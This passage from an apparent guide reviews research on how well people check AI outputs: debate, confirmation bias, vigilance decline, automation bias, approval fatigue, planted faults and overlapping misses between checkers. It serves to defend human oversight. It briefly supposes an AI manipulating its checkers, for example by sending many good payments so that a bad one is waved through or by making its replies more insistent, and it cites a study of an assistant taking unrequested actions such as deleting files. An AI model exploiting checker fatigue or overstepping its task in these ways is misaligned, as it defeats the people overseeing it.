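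People's prior beliefs and the way arguments are presented both affect their judgements. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about COVID-19, debate improved on a single adviser by 15% among people with mainstream views but by 5% among sceptics. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative styles of argument, such as padding and needless jargon, moved the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

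Some of the mistakes are avoidable. Michael and colleagues classified the roughly two dozen wrong verdicts in their debates between people. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. They suggest making judges wait at least one more round before deciding.

A judge's confidence helps somewhat in deciding which verdicts to recheck. Carro and colleagues' judges were right 61% of the time across two experiments, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only 28% of the verdicts reached that level. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

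### Surer of a wrong answer

Extra time for research can make checkers' judgements worse. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate.

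After the research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat in telling them apart. But many participants treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

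Half of the participants also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them test its answer. Their answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other participants. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done just as well by copying its answers. Experts judged that when GPT-4's answer was wrong, only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

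In an earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model, GPT-3.5, people who talked to the model scored 69%, while the model alone scored 75%. Adding short arguments for both answers raised people's score to 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's.

These results seem to contradict a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the study's transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and those who sent none did best. This suggests that people relied on what they already knew and otherwise believed the model, instead of finding its mistakes by questioning it. The pattern did not appear for questions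 about long stories, which nobody could have answered from memory.

A checker who can answer questions the AI gets wrong loses that advantage as models improve. Suppose an AI is right on 75% of questions and a person knows the answers to 20% of them. If what she knows is unrelated to what the AI gets right, she can answer those 20% herself, accept the AI's answers to the rest, and be right 80% of the time. Once the AI correctly answers every question she can, this method makes her no more accurate than the AI, and she accepts all its mistakes. A test of checkers should therefore report how many of the AI's wrong answers the checkers reject, and compare their overall score with that of someone who accepts every answer.

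### What happens over hundreds of checks

A person who passes 299 trials in one afternoon may be less accurate in the third month. Most measurements of this kind of decline come from other fields.

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported on people who watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and had to notice occasional jumps twice as long as usual. After half an hour, they noticed 10 to 15% fewer of these jumps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

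Checkers also tend to miss more faults when faults are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner imitated baggage screening by having volunteers search cluttered pictures for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and report that nothing is there.

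The drop may be smaller for the organiser, because comparing clock times differs from searching a picture. If it were as large, a designer who tested her with half of the items faulty would estimate *c* at 0.93, when in real use it would be 0.70. Making faults as rare in the trials as in real use would avoid this error, but it isn't practical. If one item in a hundred is faulty, it takes 29,900 trials to include 299 faults.

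Experts reading whole documents miss more than that. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% did not notice that a paper's results failed to support its conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors out of nine. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors. These readers had to search a long text for anything wrong, whereas a good protocol specifies exactly which entries to compare.

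People also defer to machines, a tendency usually called automation bias. In a 2012 review, mainly of medical software, Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The bias affects a clerk who sees a green tick next to a payment before she has compared the codes.

The closest evidence on approving an AI's actions comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or reject each action let through 96 of 238 unrequested ones (40%) and spent less than eight seconds on each prompt.

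Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed a harmless call to the airport. But 12 let the assistant read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete a file. This shows that people approve many requests even when the prompts are new to them, although one short session can't show a habit forming.

Companies that sell such assistants report that habit makes this worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, because people who get used to confirmation prompts start to approve them without scrutiny. It also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause this fatigue. For example, an AI could send a clerk a hundred good payments to approve so that the clerk is less likely to scrutinize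 a bad one.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Planting faults and giving feedback is the best-supported way to keep checkers accurate. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues reported that short periods with common targets and feedback after each picture helped people keep finding targets later, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. Several other remedies they tried had failed. A single course of training helps less. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that the 522 peer reviewers improved only modestly after short training packages.

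If one real claim in a hundred is faulty, adding ten planted faults to every hundred claims makes faults ten times as common and adds 10% to the work. Making half of all claims faulty would take 98 planted faults per hundred real claims and nearly double the work. Planted faults also measure *c* under real conditions, although slowly. At ten a week, collecting 299 takes 30 weeks.

A checker who can recognise planted faults will look only for those, so planted faults should vary and arrive in the same form as real claims. The AI must not know which items are tests. Someone other than the checker has to keep a list of the planted items and make sure that a planted payment never goes out, even if the checker approves it. The checker should get feedback soon after each planted fault, including those she caught.

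Vigilance declines early, so shorter sessions are a reasonable precaution, and a break every 20 or 30 minutes takes little time. Kirchner and colleagues limited each rater to four hours of work in total to reduce learning and fatigue, but they had no comparison group that worked longer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between tasks and having them regularly do the underlying task without AI. It also proposes that nobody who benefits from an approval should check it, which is easy to adopt and hard to object to. All three are suggestions rather than measured effects.

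Reducing the number of prompts may not make people more careful with the rest. In a second group in Yan's experiment, a model handled routine actions and passed on only ten of the 18, including all seven unrequested ones. People approved 46% of the unrequested actions. A third group set its own rules beforehand, mostly to "ask", and approved 67% of the unrequested actions it had to decide on. Yan points out that the comparison isn't strict, because this group saw only the actions its own rules had sent back. Still, rules help only if they settle something in advance, such as refusing any payment to an account that isn't on a printed list.

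Another common suggestion is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Recchia and colleagues' participants all did this, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose. The experiment had no group that skipped this step, so it can't show whether committing helped a little. But a fact is harder to give up than an uninformed opinion about surgery. The organiser can look up Lee's two sessions in her own records and write "overlap" before she reads the AI's reply. For narrow checks like this, committing first is probably worth the few seconds it takes.

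### A second checker

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults (10% × 10%) get past both. If they share half their misses, 5% get past both, so adding the second checker halves the number of missed faults instead of cutting it by 90%.

A third checker may add almost nothing. Suppose everyone misses the same 5% of faults, and each person independently misses 5.3% of the rest, so each person again misses 10% in total. Two people together then miss 5.3% of all faults, and three miss 5.0%. Adding more checkers cannot bring the miss rate below 5%.

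Two qualified readers can easily miss the same error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court case in which invented citations went unnoticed by both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court. The trial court relied on them in an order that a higher court later set aside. Such citations look normal to someone who only reads them, so a checker has to look up the cases.

AI reviewers have the same weakness. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system missed 29 errors. If misses were independent, two systems that each missed 29 would have only about eight misses in common, yet seven errors got past all the systems. Litvak had created all seven by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports another experiment, in which a panel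 of nine model judges was worth only about two independent votes.

Taking a vote among several people may not help much either. In Carro and colleagues' data, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individual judges in the same experiments. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in a group made little difference, with 63.0% of judges right before the discussion and 62.2% after.

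The designer can measure how much the two checkers' misses overlap by giving both the same 100 planted faults. If each misses about 10 and the misses are independent, they should have about one in common. If they have five or more in common, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, the second checker should work from different records. Neither checker should know what the AI predicts.

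A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker sees a fault in 5% of sound items and either can reject, an honest prover fails up to 10% of the time. Rechecking each apparent fault against the record removes most of these false alarms.

### Warning signs in the records

The record of each check should include the item, the result, the time taken and the checker's name. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking how acceptance rates shift as people tire, and whether the AI's style changes at the same time. A complete absence of failures also deserves attention, because a checker who normally flags 5% of sound items by mistake has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 in a row. If she does, she has probably stopped looking.

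| Sign | What it may mean | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A planted fault gets through | Ordinary error, or a real decline | Tell the checker at once, and plant more faults of the same kind. If she misses another, recheck what she has accepted since she last caught one |
| No failures for weeks, not even false alarms | Approval by habit | Plant faults that week, and have her write down both values for each comparison |
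| Checks take far less time than in the trials | She is skipping steps | Watch a session, and measure *c* again at the new speed |
| Acceptances rise late in a session | Fatigue | End sessions before that point, and recheck the late acceptances |
| Misses cluster on one kind of item | The check is too hard, or the AI has found a weak spot | Simplify that check or move it to a trusted device, and reject until then |
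| Two checkers never disagree | One copies the other, or both work from the same notes | Hide their results from each other, and give them different records |
| Second looks overturn most rejections | Too many false alarms | Make the evidence easier to read, but keep the rule for rejecting |
| The AI's replies grow longer or more insistent | It is adapting to the checker, perhaps deliberately | Enforce the fixed reply format, and test with replies of the new kind |
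| A new version of the AI arrives | The old value of *c* no longer applies | Repeat the trials before relying on the checks |
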